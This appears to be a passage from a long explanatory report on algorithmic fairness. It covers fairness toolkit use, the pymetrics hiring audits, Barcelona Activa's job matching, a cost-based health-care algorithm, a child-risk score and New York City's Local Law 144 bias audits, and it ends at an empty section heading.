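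One participant said that "if the toolkit correctly implements techniques, I have faith in it", although a correctly implemented metric can still be unsuitable. The same participant warned against concluding that a model is good because its metric is good, and four others gave similar warnings about treating metrics as boxes to tick. This suggests that people can know about the danger in general and still trust the particular output they are looking at.

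For some participants, using a toolkit led to broader discussion of fairness. After the tutorial, one newcomer came to think that bias can enter at any stage, not only through the data. Another thought a quick check might reveal a problem nobody had considered, which would then need closer examination. An experienced user used toolkit results to explain fairness to business colleagues who could not read code. Another said that toolkits offered many options for making fair models, but that their biggest benefit was making people realise that no standard series of steps produces one.

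The same tools therefore led some people to stop and think and others to run every metric. Contact with the research community or with interdisciplinary teams may explain part of the difference. All ten participants with such contact judged metrics by the use case, while half of those who had learned about metrics mainly through code looked at all of them without considering their meaning. This is only a correlation, and people who already care about fairness may be more likely to seek out such contact.

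### What developers leave in their code

Surveys can reach more people than interviews, but they still rely on self-reports. Voria, Lambiase and colleagues (2024) surveyed 181 people in the software industry for *From Expectation to Habit*. Respondents intended to adopt a fairness toolkit mainly if they expected it to perform well, and habit predicted both intention and reported use. Habit can lead developers to test every new version of a model, but it can also lead them to run the checks without thinking about them.

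In March 2025, for *Fairness Set and Forgotten*, Cannavale, Voria and colleagues (2025) searched GitHub, a site where developers share software, for projects that import any of seven fairness toolkits. They found 1,096 candidates. Nearly half were course materials, demonstrations or code for reproducing published research, and another 115 were fairness tools themselves. Only 31 were practical machine-learning projects. After removing copies and projects that used a toolkit only in documentation or sample code, the researchers had 20 left. Those projects had 5,777 commits, or saved changes, of which only 128 added, removed or altered a call to a toolkit function.

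| | Measuring unfairness | Correcting it |
|---|---|---|
| Calls in the latest version of the code | 99 | 7 |
| Median time in the code | about 620 days | 140 days |
| Middle half of the times | about 350 to 900 days | about 50 to 180 days |

Developers usually added the measuring code early, often in a project's first commit, and rarely changed it afterwards. Correction code appeared in only four projects, typically one to two years after the measuring code, and developers removed two of the correction functions within a month. They seldom explained in commit messages why they had chosen a particular metric or threshold. Cannavale and colleagues call this pattern "set-and-forget" and warn that it creates a false sense of security, because a model's fairness can change as the model and its data change.

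Seven correction calls don't prove that developers ignored the unfairness they measured. Some may have found no gap, collected better data or written their own fix. The experiments on levelling down also found that a toolkit's correction can make a model worse for everyone, so leaving it out may be the right decision. Companies may also leave it out for worse reasons. One of Balayn's participants worried about how the public would react if a company admitted to flipping some of its model's decisions to reduce a gap.

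The figures for how long metrics stay in the code are less reliable than the counts. By the dates listed in the paper, 17 of the 20 projects lasted less than six months from first commit to last, and only one lasted more than 620 days. A median of 620 days therefore cannot describe a typical project, and a metric left in a project that ended after ten weeks cannot be called forgotten. The longest-running project, KServe, is a platform for running models and accounts for 31% of all the commits. It has 4,099 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to follow, while none of the others has more than two.

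Some of the 20 may not be practical projects. Ten began and ended between September and December 2024, and two of those have what looks like the same course code in their names, so they could be student work. Five forecast share prices, air quality or energy demand, where it is unclear who a fairness metric would protect. The search also missed toolkit functions that developers had renamed and checks they had written themselves.

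The study is still good evidence that few applied projects on GitHub import these toolkits, and that those that do mostly use them to measure fairness, but it doesn't cover companies' private code. Running a fairness check for years also requires someone to maintain the toolkit. *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (2025) examined 50 fairness tools on GitHub and found that some were better maintained than others.

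### Checklists and the organisations that use them

A checklist can include questions that a toolkit leaves out, such as who might be hurt, alongside measures such as error rates. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners over repeated rounds. They found that a checklist could turn improvised efforts into a regular process and strengthen the position of individuals who push for fairness. An employee who wants to delay a launch can point to an unfinished item on an agreed list, which is easier than defending a personal worry.

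They also warned that people may misuse a checklist that does not meet practitioners' needs. A team facing a deadline can tick an item about possible harms without speaking to anyone outside the office, so an auditor can conclude from a fully ticked checklist only that someone completed it. The same study found that pressure to release products quickly discouraged practitioners from raising concerns, and a checklist does not relieve that pressure.

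Whether a checklist works depends partly on the organisation's culture. Several of Balayn's participants said their employers gave them no time to investigate harms, and some did the work as volunteers. Clients and managers often set no requirements about harm. Very few participants could say who was responsible for harms, and many said they could report a problem but that whoever had requested the model would decide whether to release it. A checklist could have an effect there only if someone had paid time to answer the questions, access to the people affected, and the authority to stop a release.

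The resulting *AI Fairness Checklist* also warns that looking at each group separately may hide harm to people who belong to more than one. Suppose an employer has 100 applicants in each of four groups and selects 20 Black women, 40 Black men, 40 white women and 20 white men. The selection rate is 30% for women, men, Black applicants and white applicants. An audit that tests sex and race separately would report two perfect impact ratios, although the employer selects Black women at half the rate of Black men.

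A general checklist can prompt a team to look for such combinations but cannot identify the ones that matter in a particular hospital or bank. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (Madaio, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a common weakness of general-purpose resources, which can lack the relevance or detail a team needs to use them. Someone has to adapt the items to the system, which takes time and knowledge of the people involved.

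### Whom toolkit makers expect to do the work

*Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2023) examined 27 AI ethics toolkits to find out who their makers expected to use them and how. The toolkits included checklists, workshop exercises and software such as AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn. The makers mostly addressed technical staff. They listed developers as an audience for six toolkits and data scientists for six, but community groups for only one. Many makers urged developers to involve the people a system affects, but offered little guidance on how to find these people or how to address the difference in power between them and the company.

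Much of the advice also assumed that developers could act on what they found. The makers of Deon, a program that generates ethics checklists, aim their reminders at developers who "have influence over how data science gets done". The people Balayn and colleagues interviewed often had much less influence. Only one of the 27 toolkits included resources to help employees organise and gain more power at work. Wong and colleagues collected the toolkits in 2021 and studied the documents, not the users, so their findings concern what toolkit makers expected at the time.

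Several toolkit makers plainly warn users about their tools' limits. The documentation for AI Fairness 360 and the paper that introduced the toolkit both state that its metrics do not cover all of fairness. Google's What-If Tool, which lets users explore how a model's predictions change, comes with the advice that people, not computers, should decide what counts as fair. Fairlearn's makers define unfairness by its effects on people. A company that claims one of these tools has proved its system fair is therefore going against the makers' guidance. Other makers were less careful. The documentation for one toolkit in the set stated that its report would "evaluate the current model as fair" if every metric passed.

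It is unclear how much Fairlearn's warnings help. Balayn and colleagues found that practitioners did not always seem to take them into account. The newcomers in their study never saw the warnings, which makes it a somewhat harsh test of the toolkit for beginners, but the experienced users had had more chance to read them and showed no related difference. Direct contact with developers may work better. One participant, whose company had invited a Fairlearn developer to run workshops, remembered the message that fairness code is of little use to people who do not understand what they are doing.

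Researchers disagree somewhat about how to improve the tools. Balayn and colleagues suggest slowing users down with pop-up warnings, attention checks and training before first use, though they worry that these could become new boxes to tick. Cannavale and colleagues want checks that take less effort, with one-line commands, sensible defaults and automatic alerts whenever a metric gets worse. Automated checks would catch a gap that appears after launch, which a single test before release cannot do, but they would keep measuring only what the developer chose at the start. An insurer could receive a report every night that its model is equally accurate for men and women without anyone asking whether people who need more medical care should pay more for insurance.

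## Records of deployed systems that looked fair on one measure

Records from deployed systems show how algorithms treated real applicants and patients. One unusually large set comes from pymetrics, the hiring company that called an impact ratio above 0.8 a legal requirement. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made through pymetrics between December 2018 and December 2022, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The company supplied the data under an agreement that let it request the removal of confidential information but not veto the findings.

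### A vendor whose overall figures passed

Applicants to a pymetrics client play 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in its database. The model rates applicants by how they played and recommends those who score above 0.5, about 58% of applicants for an average position. Bommasani and colleagues count everyone else as rejected, because the average position attracts 2,404 applications and recruiters are unlikely to read the ones the model didn't recommend.

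Pooled across all employers, the recommendations pass the four-fifths rule for every racial group. Position by position, many of them fail.

| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, all positions pooled | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Impact ratio from the pooled rates | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Positions tested | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 47 (5.32%) | 82 (10.62%) | 6 (0.80%) | 4 (0.46%) |
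| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 14.74% | 25.87% | 1.56% | 0.82% |

(The paper also gives an aggregate ratio of 0.84 for Black applicants, apparently an average over positions. That passes too.)

About a tenth of the positions tested had adverse impact on Black applicants, but those positions received a quarter of Black people's applications. If the models had recommended Black applicants for these jobs at the same rate as the most successful group, they would have recommended 11,513 more of their applications. For Asian applicants the figure is 29,320.

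Two invented jobs show how an average can hide this.

| | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Job 2 | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both jobs | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule, even though the combined total is perfectly balanced between the groups. A member of group A who wanted job 1 gains nothing when the model for the other job favors group A. Bommasani and colleagues compare this to a vendor that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses.

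In the pymetrics data, pooling mainly diluted large gaps with small ones from other jobs, rather than cancelling out gaps in opposite directions. Adverse impact on Black applicants appeared in 82 positions, and adverse impact on White applicants in only four. Even grouping positions by type of occupation hid the problem, except in architecture and engineering, where the ratio was 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

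The US guidelines cover one employer's selection for one job, so a ratio pooled over 156 employers doesn't measure what the guidelines cover. However, New York City's guidance for its compulsory audits appears to allow such pooling.

Bommasani and colleagues counted a position as having adverse impact only if its ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. To test significance, they calculated *z* for each position and applied the usual cut-off of 1.96. But with hundreds of positions to test, chance alone will push some past 1.96, so they also applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It aims to limit the false discovery rate, which is the share of flagged positions where chance explains the gap.

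The correction uses each job's *p*-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the model treated both groups alike. It ranks the *m* *p*-values from smallest to largest and gives the *k*th a limit of 0.05 × *k*/*m*. It then finds the last *p*-value within its limit and flags that job and all those ranked before it. Suppose five jobs have *p*-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30. Their limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the correction flags the first three jobs. The fourth job's gap would have counted as significant if that job had been the only one tested.

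Without the correction, 136 positions instead of 82 had adverse impact on Black applicants. If the correction works as intended, chance should account for only about four of the 82. An agency investigating a single employer might reasonably use the uncorrected result, since it isn't searching through hundreds of jobs.

A more serious limitation is that race is missing for about 60% of applicants, and the researchers tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had stated theirs. This must leave out some affected people and positions, and the researchers expect it to make their totals too low. But it could bias the ratios in either direction if applicants who state their race play the games differently from those who don't.

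The data also record recommendations, not hires, and employers used the recommendations in different ways. Bommasani and colleagues cannot tell whether the games predict good work, or whether pymetrics could have built a less discriminatory model that served the employer equally well. Many applicants lived outside the United States, where the four-fifths rule has no legal role. The study therefore establishes disparities that would justify investigating particular jobs, but it does not establish that any employer broke the law.

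### Why the company's own checks came out clean

In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) stated that it "proactively" removed bias from each algorithm to comply with EEOC rules. That year, Kassir and colleagues at the company published selection rates for many demographic groups and found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny. According to Bommasani and colleagues, Kassir's team reported only totals across all applications. The pooled rates in the new study by Bommasani and colleagues agree with those totals, so neither team had miscalculated.

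Pymetrics paid for an academic audit of its system, and in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues wrote that "pymetrics passed this audit". Because the company was paying, the auditors took precautions: it paid the university in advance, and the contract and budget are public. They confirmed that the source code applied the four-fifths rule correctly and didn't train models on race or sex. When they tested the system with deliberately biased data, no biased model passed the checks. Before a model went live, one of the company's data scientists had to complete a checklist of more than 100 questions, and a second had to review it.

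All of this concerned models that were not yet in use. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes the test data as typically covering more than 10,000 people from the pymetrics database, with equal numbers from each protected group. The applicants for a particular job can be very different from the people in the test data. A model that favours fast reactions will pass if the Black and White people in the test data react equally fast, but it may fail if one employer's Black applicants happen to be older than its White applicants and so tend to react more slowly. This would explain why a model passes in testing and fails in use, though Bommasani and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

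Under the contract, the auditors also agreed not to question the four-fifths rule as the test or to examine combined groups such as Black women. The audit did not cover the company's yearly checks on models already in use, or whether the games measure anything relevant to a job. The auditors stated these exclusions clearly, but an employer that heard only that pymetrics had passed could easily have thought the audit covered live results.

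### The same people rejected again and again

An impact ratio compares groups, so it can't show whether the same individuals are rejected everywhere. Bommasani and colleagues looked for this pattern among people who had applied for several jobs through pymetrics. Of those with four applications, 10% were never recommended. If the decisions had been independent, with the average rejection rate of 42%, about 3% would have been rejected all four times.

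According to the abstract, 4% of people with ten applications failed all ten. Only 522 people made exactly ten applications, so this is about 21 people. Independent decisions at the average rate would have produced fewer than one. The excess appears at every number of applications the researchers examined, so it is very unlikely to be chance.

Some repeated rejections result from shared models and reused data. Employers shared 42 of the models, so someone who applied to two companies with the same model could get the same score twice and have no second chance. More often the models were different but used the same data, because pymetrics stores a person's game results and reuses them for any application in the next 330 days. One poor performance could therefore hurt a person's applications to several employers during that time.

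Another possible reason is that some applicants were less suitable for most of the jobs. The study has no independent measure of ability, so it can't rule this out. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Repeated rejection there was about as common as it would be if the companies had decided independently. But Kline and colleagues wrote the résumés to be equally appealing, so little in them could have made one invented applicant fail everywhere. Real applicants differ much more, and their rejections would probably be correlated even if every employer used its own test.

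A simulation is more informative about what applicants could do. At the researchers' request, pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, which produced usable results for 939 people. Each of them got a recommendation from at least 52 models. When the researchers limited each person to models that shared applicants with the ones that person had actually applied to, people needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, though most people in the data had made only one. Ten would have been enough if the models' decisions had been independent.

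### Barcelona's employment service

A vendor's records begin when somebody applies and end when the model makes its recommendation. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) follows candidates through more of the hiring process at Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, which finds candidates for employers. The audit covers about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy.

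When an employer sends in a vacancy, an analyst at the agency turns it into search terms and filters for TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform. The analyst reads the resulting profiles and draws up a shortlist, and the employer makes the final choice. The agency keeps no record of the search terms, the people the search left out or the reasons for a shortlist. TalentClue's owner hasn't told the agency how the platform ranks people, but the platform's filters include sex and age.

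Overall, men and women did about equally well. Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. This works out at an impact ratio of about 0.93. An auditor who stopped there would have passed the system, but the shortlists tell a different story:

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
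| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women were as likely as men to be shortlisted for part-time and low-paid jobs, but less likely to be shortlisted for full-time or better-paid ones. The vacancies that analysts matched to women also paid an average of €1,147 a year less. The gap favored men in 15 of 20 sectors, so women's choice of sector doesn't fully explain it.

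The total hid these differences because it combined all kinds of job and, like the employer's defence in *Connecticut v. Teal*, covered only the end of the process. It is also less reliable than it seems, because Barcelona Activa doesn't systematically collect information on what employers do with the shortlists.

The gaps at 0.786 and 0.83 are both significant by the audit's tests, and both keep women off shortlists, so it matters little that only 0.786 is below 0.8. The more useful finding is that the gap appears in all but the lowest-paid work.

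The agency's records include nobody aged 55 or over at any stage, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Comparing selection rates could not have revealed this, because a group with no candidates has no selection rate. Galdón-Clavell noticed the gap by comparing the records with a labour force survey. Older people may not have registered, the system may have filtered them out, or someone may have removed them when cutting or cleaning the data. Galdón-Clavell acknowledges this last possibility, and a complete absence over five years looks more like a missing block of data than discrimination by many separate analysts. Whatever the cause, auditors cannot use these records to assess how the service treats older workers.

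The result for non-binary candidates is weaker than it first appears because it rests on only 285 entries, and one person can have several. The agency shortlisted ten of these entries (3.5%), whereas the men's rate of 11.9% would have given about 34. According to the audit, the agency also forwarded no non-binary candidate to an employer in five years, but forwarding was rare for everybody. Even at the rate for Spanish candidates, about 0.5%, the expected number from 285 entries is only one or two, and there would be none by chance more than a fifth of the time. Galdón-Clavell calls the finding indicative, which seems right for the shortlisting gap.

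The data don't include skills or experience, which analysts presumably considered, so the audit can't show how much of any gap comes from the candidates, the platform or the analysts. The significance tests treat repeated entries for the same person as independent, so they overstate the certainty of the results. The paper reports that 24% of records don't list a gender, yet it counts more than 240,000 entries each for men and women, which together make up nearly all of them. Men's overall shortlisting rate is higher than their rate in any of the three salary bands, so the salary analysis must leave out many entries.

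Galdón-Clavell also works for Eticas, the auditing firm whose method the study used. The paper recommends continuous monitoring supported by independent evaluators, which would benefit a firm like Eticas. An EU research project funded the work. The paper's strongest evidence for monitoring is that the gap in shortlisting rates between men and women shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall rate fell from about 18% to 9%. Assuming roughly equal numbers of men and women, the impact ratio would have been about 0.7 in 2017 and 0.87 in 2022, so the agency would have failed an audit in the first year and passed one in the last.

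### Cost in place of need

The best-known case of a misleading measure is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex conditions. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and the prediction was used as a measure of need. Cost was a proxy target, a measurable quantity that stands in for what matters.

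*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a health-care algorithm that predicted patients' costs without using race, and its predictions were accurate for every group. But at the same score, Black patients had 26.3% more active chronic conditions than White patients. Black patients had worse access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill White patients, and the algorithm correctly predicted lower costs for them.

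The algorithm had broken no regulator's rule, but *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* estimates that correcting the disparity, so that equal scores meant equal illness, would raise the share of Black patients among those who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

An invented example shows that such a system can pass many fairness checks. Two groups have 1,000 patients each, and a programme accepts everyone whose predicted cost is at least $10,000 a year. Each chronic condition leads to $2,500 of care in group A, but only $2,000 in group B, where people find it harder to see a doctor. A patient therefore needs four conditions to qualify in group A and five in group B. Suppose 100 people in group A have four or more conditions, while in group B 100 have exactly four and another 100 have five or more. The programme accepts 100 people from each group, for an impact ratio of 1.0. Its cost predictions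 are exactly right in both groups, so every error metric that treats cost as the truth is also perfect. Yet the 100 people in group B with exactly four conditions get no help from the programme, while people in group A with the same number do.

The real algorithm would probably have passed the four-fifths rule for Black patients easily. Black patients account for 11% of the records in a synthetic version of the data that the original researchers released. If their share of the original records was similar, they were about 1.7 times as likely as White patients to get into the programme. An auditor looking only at selection rates might then have worried about the White patients. But Black patients were sicker on average, and the algorithm still gave them too few places.

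Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) re-examined this synthetic data in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* The data covers 48,784 patient-years. They converted the cost-based score into a predicted number of chronic conditions, though the vendor had never used it that way, and compared the predictions with what patients had. On average, the score predicted 1.35 conditions and patients had 1.36. They then sorted patients into five clusters by the characteristics that best predict illness. In the sickest cluster, which held a third of the records, the score predicted 0.78 conditions too few. It predicted too many in the four healthier clusters, so the errors cancelled out in the average.

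This breakdown separates two sources of the racial gap. About half of Black patients' records were in the cluster where the score underestimated everyone's illness, compared with a third of White patients' records. Within that cluster, the score also underestimated Black patients' illness by 0.61 conditions more than White patients'. Better predictions for very sick people would help with the first source but wouldn't necessarily fix the second.

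Modenesi and colleagues also trained two new models that differed only in their target, with one predicting illness and the other predicting cost. The illness model had a racial gap of 0.13 conditions, which was 0.47 smaller than the cost model's. Unlike the illness model, the cost model also overestimated women's illness by 0.73 conditions more than men's, a fault that a check on race alone would have missed.

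These results describe the synthetic records, not the original patients. They support the 2019 diagnosis but don't establish whether hospitals have since changed their algorithms. The number of recorded conditions is also a proxy for need. It is closer to need than cost is, but it could still understate illness among people with poor access to care, because those who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses.

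Much of the debate in medicine since 2019 has concerned a different problem, the use of race as an input to clinical calculators. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (2026) counts at least 42 that use race or ethnicity and describes a movement to reconsider them. Removing race would not have fixed the cost algorithm, which never used it.

### The target that was easiest to predict

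Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, describe a system that scores 3.9 million children in a Latin American country. The government presented the score as a child's risk of having their rights violated, and local offices used it to decide which children to look at first. The model actually predicted a proxy for that risk, which was whether a child would enter a protection programme that involved separation from the family. The developers had tested five possible targets and chosen this one because the model predicted it best.

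Many children suffer serious abuse or neglect without ever entering such a programme, because it is full, a judge decides against it or the agency never hears of them. A model trained on past separations flags children who resemble the agency's old cases. An auditor who uses separation as the true outcome will count a child the agency overlooked as a correct negative, so better error rates would not bring that child to anyone's attention.

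Even on its own terms, the model was less impressive than its headline figure. The developers reported an area under the curve of 0.94, so the model usually ranked a child who was later separated above one who wasn't. At the threshold in use, which flagged the top 5% of scores, the model found 73% of the separated children. About 3 children in 1,000 were separated. In a district of 100,000 children, the system would therefore flag 5,000, of whom 219 would later be separated, and would miss 81 others. A flag would be right about 4% of the time. (Galdon Clavell and Magaard attribute the high 0.94 to the rarity of separation, but this statistic doesn't depend on how common the outcome is. It misleads because it summarises every possible threshold instead of the one in use.)

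The auditors used Aequitas and found other problems. The model predicted higher risk for indigenous children than for other children, although the developers had deliberately left out indigenous status. Children with national citizenship were 1.62 times as likely as foreign children to get a high-risk prediction. Many migrant children have no national identity number and were probably missing from the data, so the lower rate for foreign children was not necessarily leniency towards migrants. The system was least able to identify children in a group that plausibly needed it more. The model also scored 16- and 17-year-olds every month, although its training data contained none.

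Outsiders can't check any of this. Eticas, the firm behind the Barcelona audit, delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned the report never published it. The 2026 paper gives the findings without naming the country. It also reviews audits elsewhere in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and southern Asia, and counts fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of deployed systems in ten years. The paper recommends that funders require independent evaluation, which would again create work for firms like Eticas. Still, it describes the proxy target specifically enough to be useful, and the description closely matches the health-care case.

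### Finding the right statistic

Pooling, a narrow scope and a proxy target can each make a system look fair on a metric, and fixing one does little to fix the others. Pooling is the easiest to fix because a hiring vendor already knows which position each application was for and can calculate a ratio for each position without new data. Correcting a narrow scope requires outside information, such as the labour force survey that showed older workers were missing in Barcelona, or records that nobody has kept, such as the analysts' search terms.

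Breaking the results down into smaller groups does not fix a proxy target. An auditor could divide the health-care data by hospital, age and sex, compare predicted with actual cost in every cell, and find nothing wrong. The harm shows up only when the predictions are compared with a different outcome, such as chronic illness. Choosing that outcome requires someone to know what the programme is for and notice that spending is a poor guide to that purpose.

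Better-chosen statistics revealed all three problems. Bommasani and colleagues applied the same four-fifths rule as pymetrics, but to one job at a time, and the health-care finding came from simply comparing how ill patients with equal scores were. These cases are therefore good evidence that the choice of statistic shouldn't be left to a vendor or a toolkit's default settings, though they are poor evidence for giving up on measurement.

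Finer comparisons, however, soon leave too few people to compare. Bommasani and colleagues could test fewer than half of the 1,746 positions for adverse impact on Black applicants. Modenesi and colleagues had the same difficulty auditing a score that predicts deaths in intensive care. They had more than 23,000 hospital stays, but could compare Black and White patients in only two clusters, and couldn't compare Hispanic and White patients at all because too few hospitals treated most of the Hispanic patients. Their method marks such comparisons as untested so that readers don't mistake a lack of data for a pass.

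## Studies of New York City's compulsory bias audits

Pymetrics had its hiring models audited voluntarily, but since July 2023 New York City has required bias audits from employers that use similar tools. The City Council passed the requirement, Local Law 144, in 2021. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Researchers have since studied how many employers publish an audit, what the audits contain and how well the city enforces the law.

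### What Local Law 144 requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence to score, classify or recommend people. The software must also "substantially" assist or replace human judgement in hiring or promotion. The city's rules define "substantially" narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other single factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other sources, including people.

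The job must be based at an office in the city at least part of the time, or be a remote job attached to one. Screening counts as an employment decision, so an employer can't escape the law by leaving the final choice to a manager. Searching a database of CVs and inviting people to apply do not count. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers for employers, explains the main duties:

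1. The employer makes sure that an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The auditor cannot work for the employer or the vendor, have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or have a significant financial interest in either company. The city does not approve auditors.
2. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination, such as Hispanic women. If the tool gives scores, the share of each group above the median score takes the place of the selection rate.
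3. The employer publishes a summary on its website. It includes the ratios, the number of applicants in each group, the number whose sex or race is unknown, the source of the data and the date the employer began using the tool.
4. The employer tells applicants who live in the city that it uses such a tool, and what the tool assesses, at least ten business days beforehand. A general notice on its website is enough.

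Applicants may ask for a different selection process, but the employer has to offer one only if another law requires it, for example because of a disability.

The auditor is supposed to use records of real applicants and may not guess anyone's race or sex. Several employers may pool their records, even if they were filling different kinds of jobs. Pooling can hide gaps at individual positions, as it did at pymetrics. If there are too few real records, the auditor may use test data, for which the department has set no standards. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the rules also leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

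### What the law leaves out

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 can publish the figure and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

The audit also doesn't cover age, disability or pregnancy, and it doesn't test whether the tool identifies good workers. A tool that scored applicants at random would have impact ratios close to 1.0 in a large enough sample.

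The audit also doesn't cover the rest of the hiring process, so it would miss a recruiter who interviews more of the recommended men than of the recommended women. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), two auditors at Eticas, compare such an audit to judging a finished dish by one ingredient.

They also object to a rule that lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the census figures they cite, women of two or more races and men of two or more races each make up less than 2% of the city's population, but together they number more than 230,000 people. The rule guards against unreliable ratios for very small groups, but an auditor could instead publish such a ratio with a warning or combine several years of records.

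### Employers decide whether the law applies

Suppose two employers rent the same scoring tool. The first gives the score 40% of the weight in its decisions, and the interview and CV 30% each. The second gives the score 35% and the interview 40%. Only the first employer needs an audit, because it gives the score more weight than any other factor. Applicants can't see either employer's weights.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested what an applicant could find out. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students looked for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They searched the employers' websites and the employers' pages on two job sites, but didn't apply for any jobs. The researchers checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

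| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The 5% may be too high for employers of this type, because the researchers drew their sample from a list that included some employers they already knew had published audits. But the counts may be too low in other respects, because some employers send the notice by email or post, which the students could not have seen, and many websites were hard to search. Students often found nothing after clicking through 17 to 19 pages. The sample also consisted mainly of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it does not represent shops and warehouses well.

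Wright and colleagues argue that nobody outside the companies can tell whether the 95% of employers for which no report was found broke the law. An employer might not use a hiring algorithm at all, or might give one too little weight for the law to apply. It may be waiting for an auditor, or may have put the report where nobody can find it. It may also be hiding an unfavourable report. The researchers call this situation "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't.

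Of the 26 employers that completed the researchers' survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company reported that it used such tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for jobs in New York. Another employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law didn't cover its tool. The law has therefore affected some employers in ways that can't be seen by counting audit reports.

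A later, longer search by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) had a similar result. For *Auditing the Audits*, they spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, although more than 98% of those companies use software to manage job applications. That gap isn't a violation rate either, since some of this software only stores and sorts documents.

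Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any system that reduces an applicant's data to a simple score or ranking, whatever weight the employer claims to give it. Both employers in the example would then need an audit.

### What the published ratios show

The 18 reports that Wright and colleagues found contained only 13 different audits, because several employers had posted the same audit of a shared tool. Those 13 audits included 386 impact ratios, of which nine were below 0.8, so 97.7% met the four-fifths rule. Wright and colleagues give the figure as 96%, and Gerchick and colleagues repeat it, but it doesn't match the paper's own counts. It can't be a share of the different audits either, because 12 out of 13 would be 92%.

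Gerchick and colleagues got a less favorable result by counting audits instead of ratios. They treated each combination of tool and job as one audit, and 53% of the 116 audits in their 44 reports had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible because each audit contains many ratios. If every ratio had an independent 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, an audit with 20 ratios would have a 37% chance of including at least one low ratio. The second collection is also larger and more recent. All of its low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex. Some of them are probably chance results in small groups.

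The published audits may also be more favourable than audits as a whole. Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed auditors for *Auditing Work*. In the summary by Wright and colleagues, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. According to Gerchick and colleagues, auditors also had trouble getting the data they needed, and worried that the loose rules would let dishonest companies choose favourable data. This evidence relies on the recollections of people who sell audits rather than on counts, though they had little obvious reason to invent clients who withheld their audits.

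An employer with a bad ratio has a financial reason to hide it. The fine for a violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit that uses the published ratio as evidence could cost much more. Federal agencies have since retreated from disparate-impact cases, which reduces the risk, but workers can still sue.

Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 60 get good results. If 48 of those 60 publish, but only 4 of the 40 with bad results do, then 92% of the published audits will be good. Wright and colleagues found one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. They don't know why, and the employer may have stopped using the tool.

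### Missing and invented applicants

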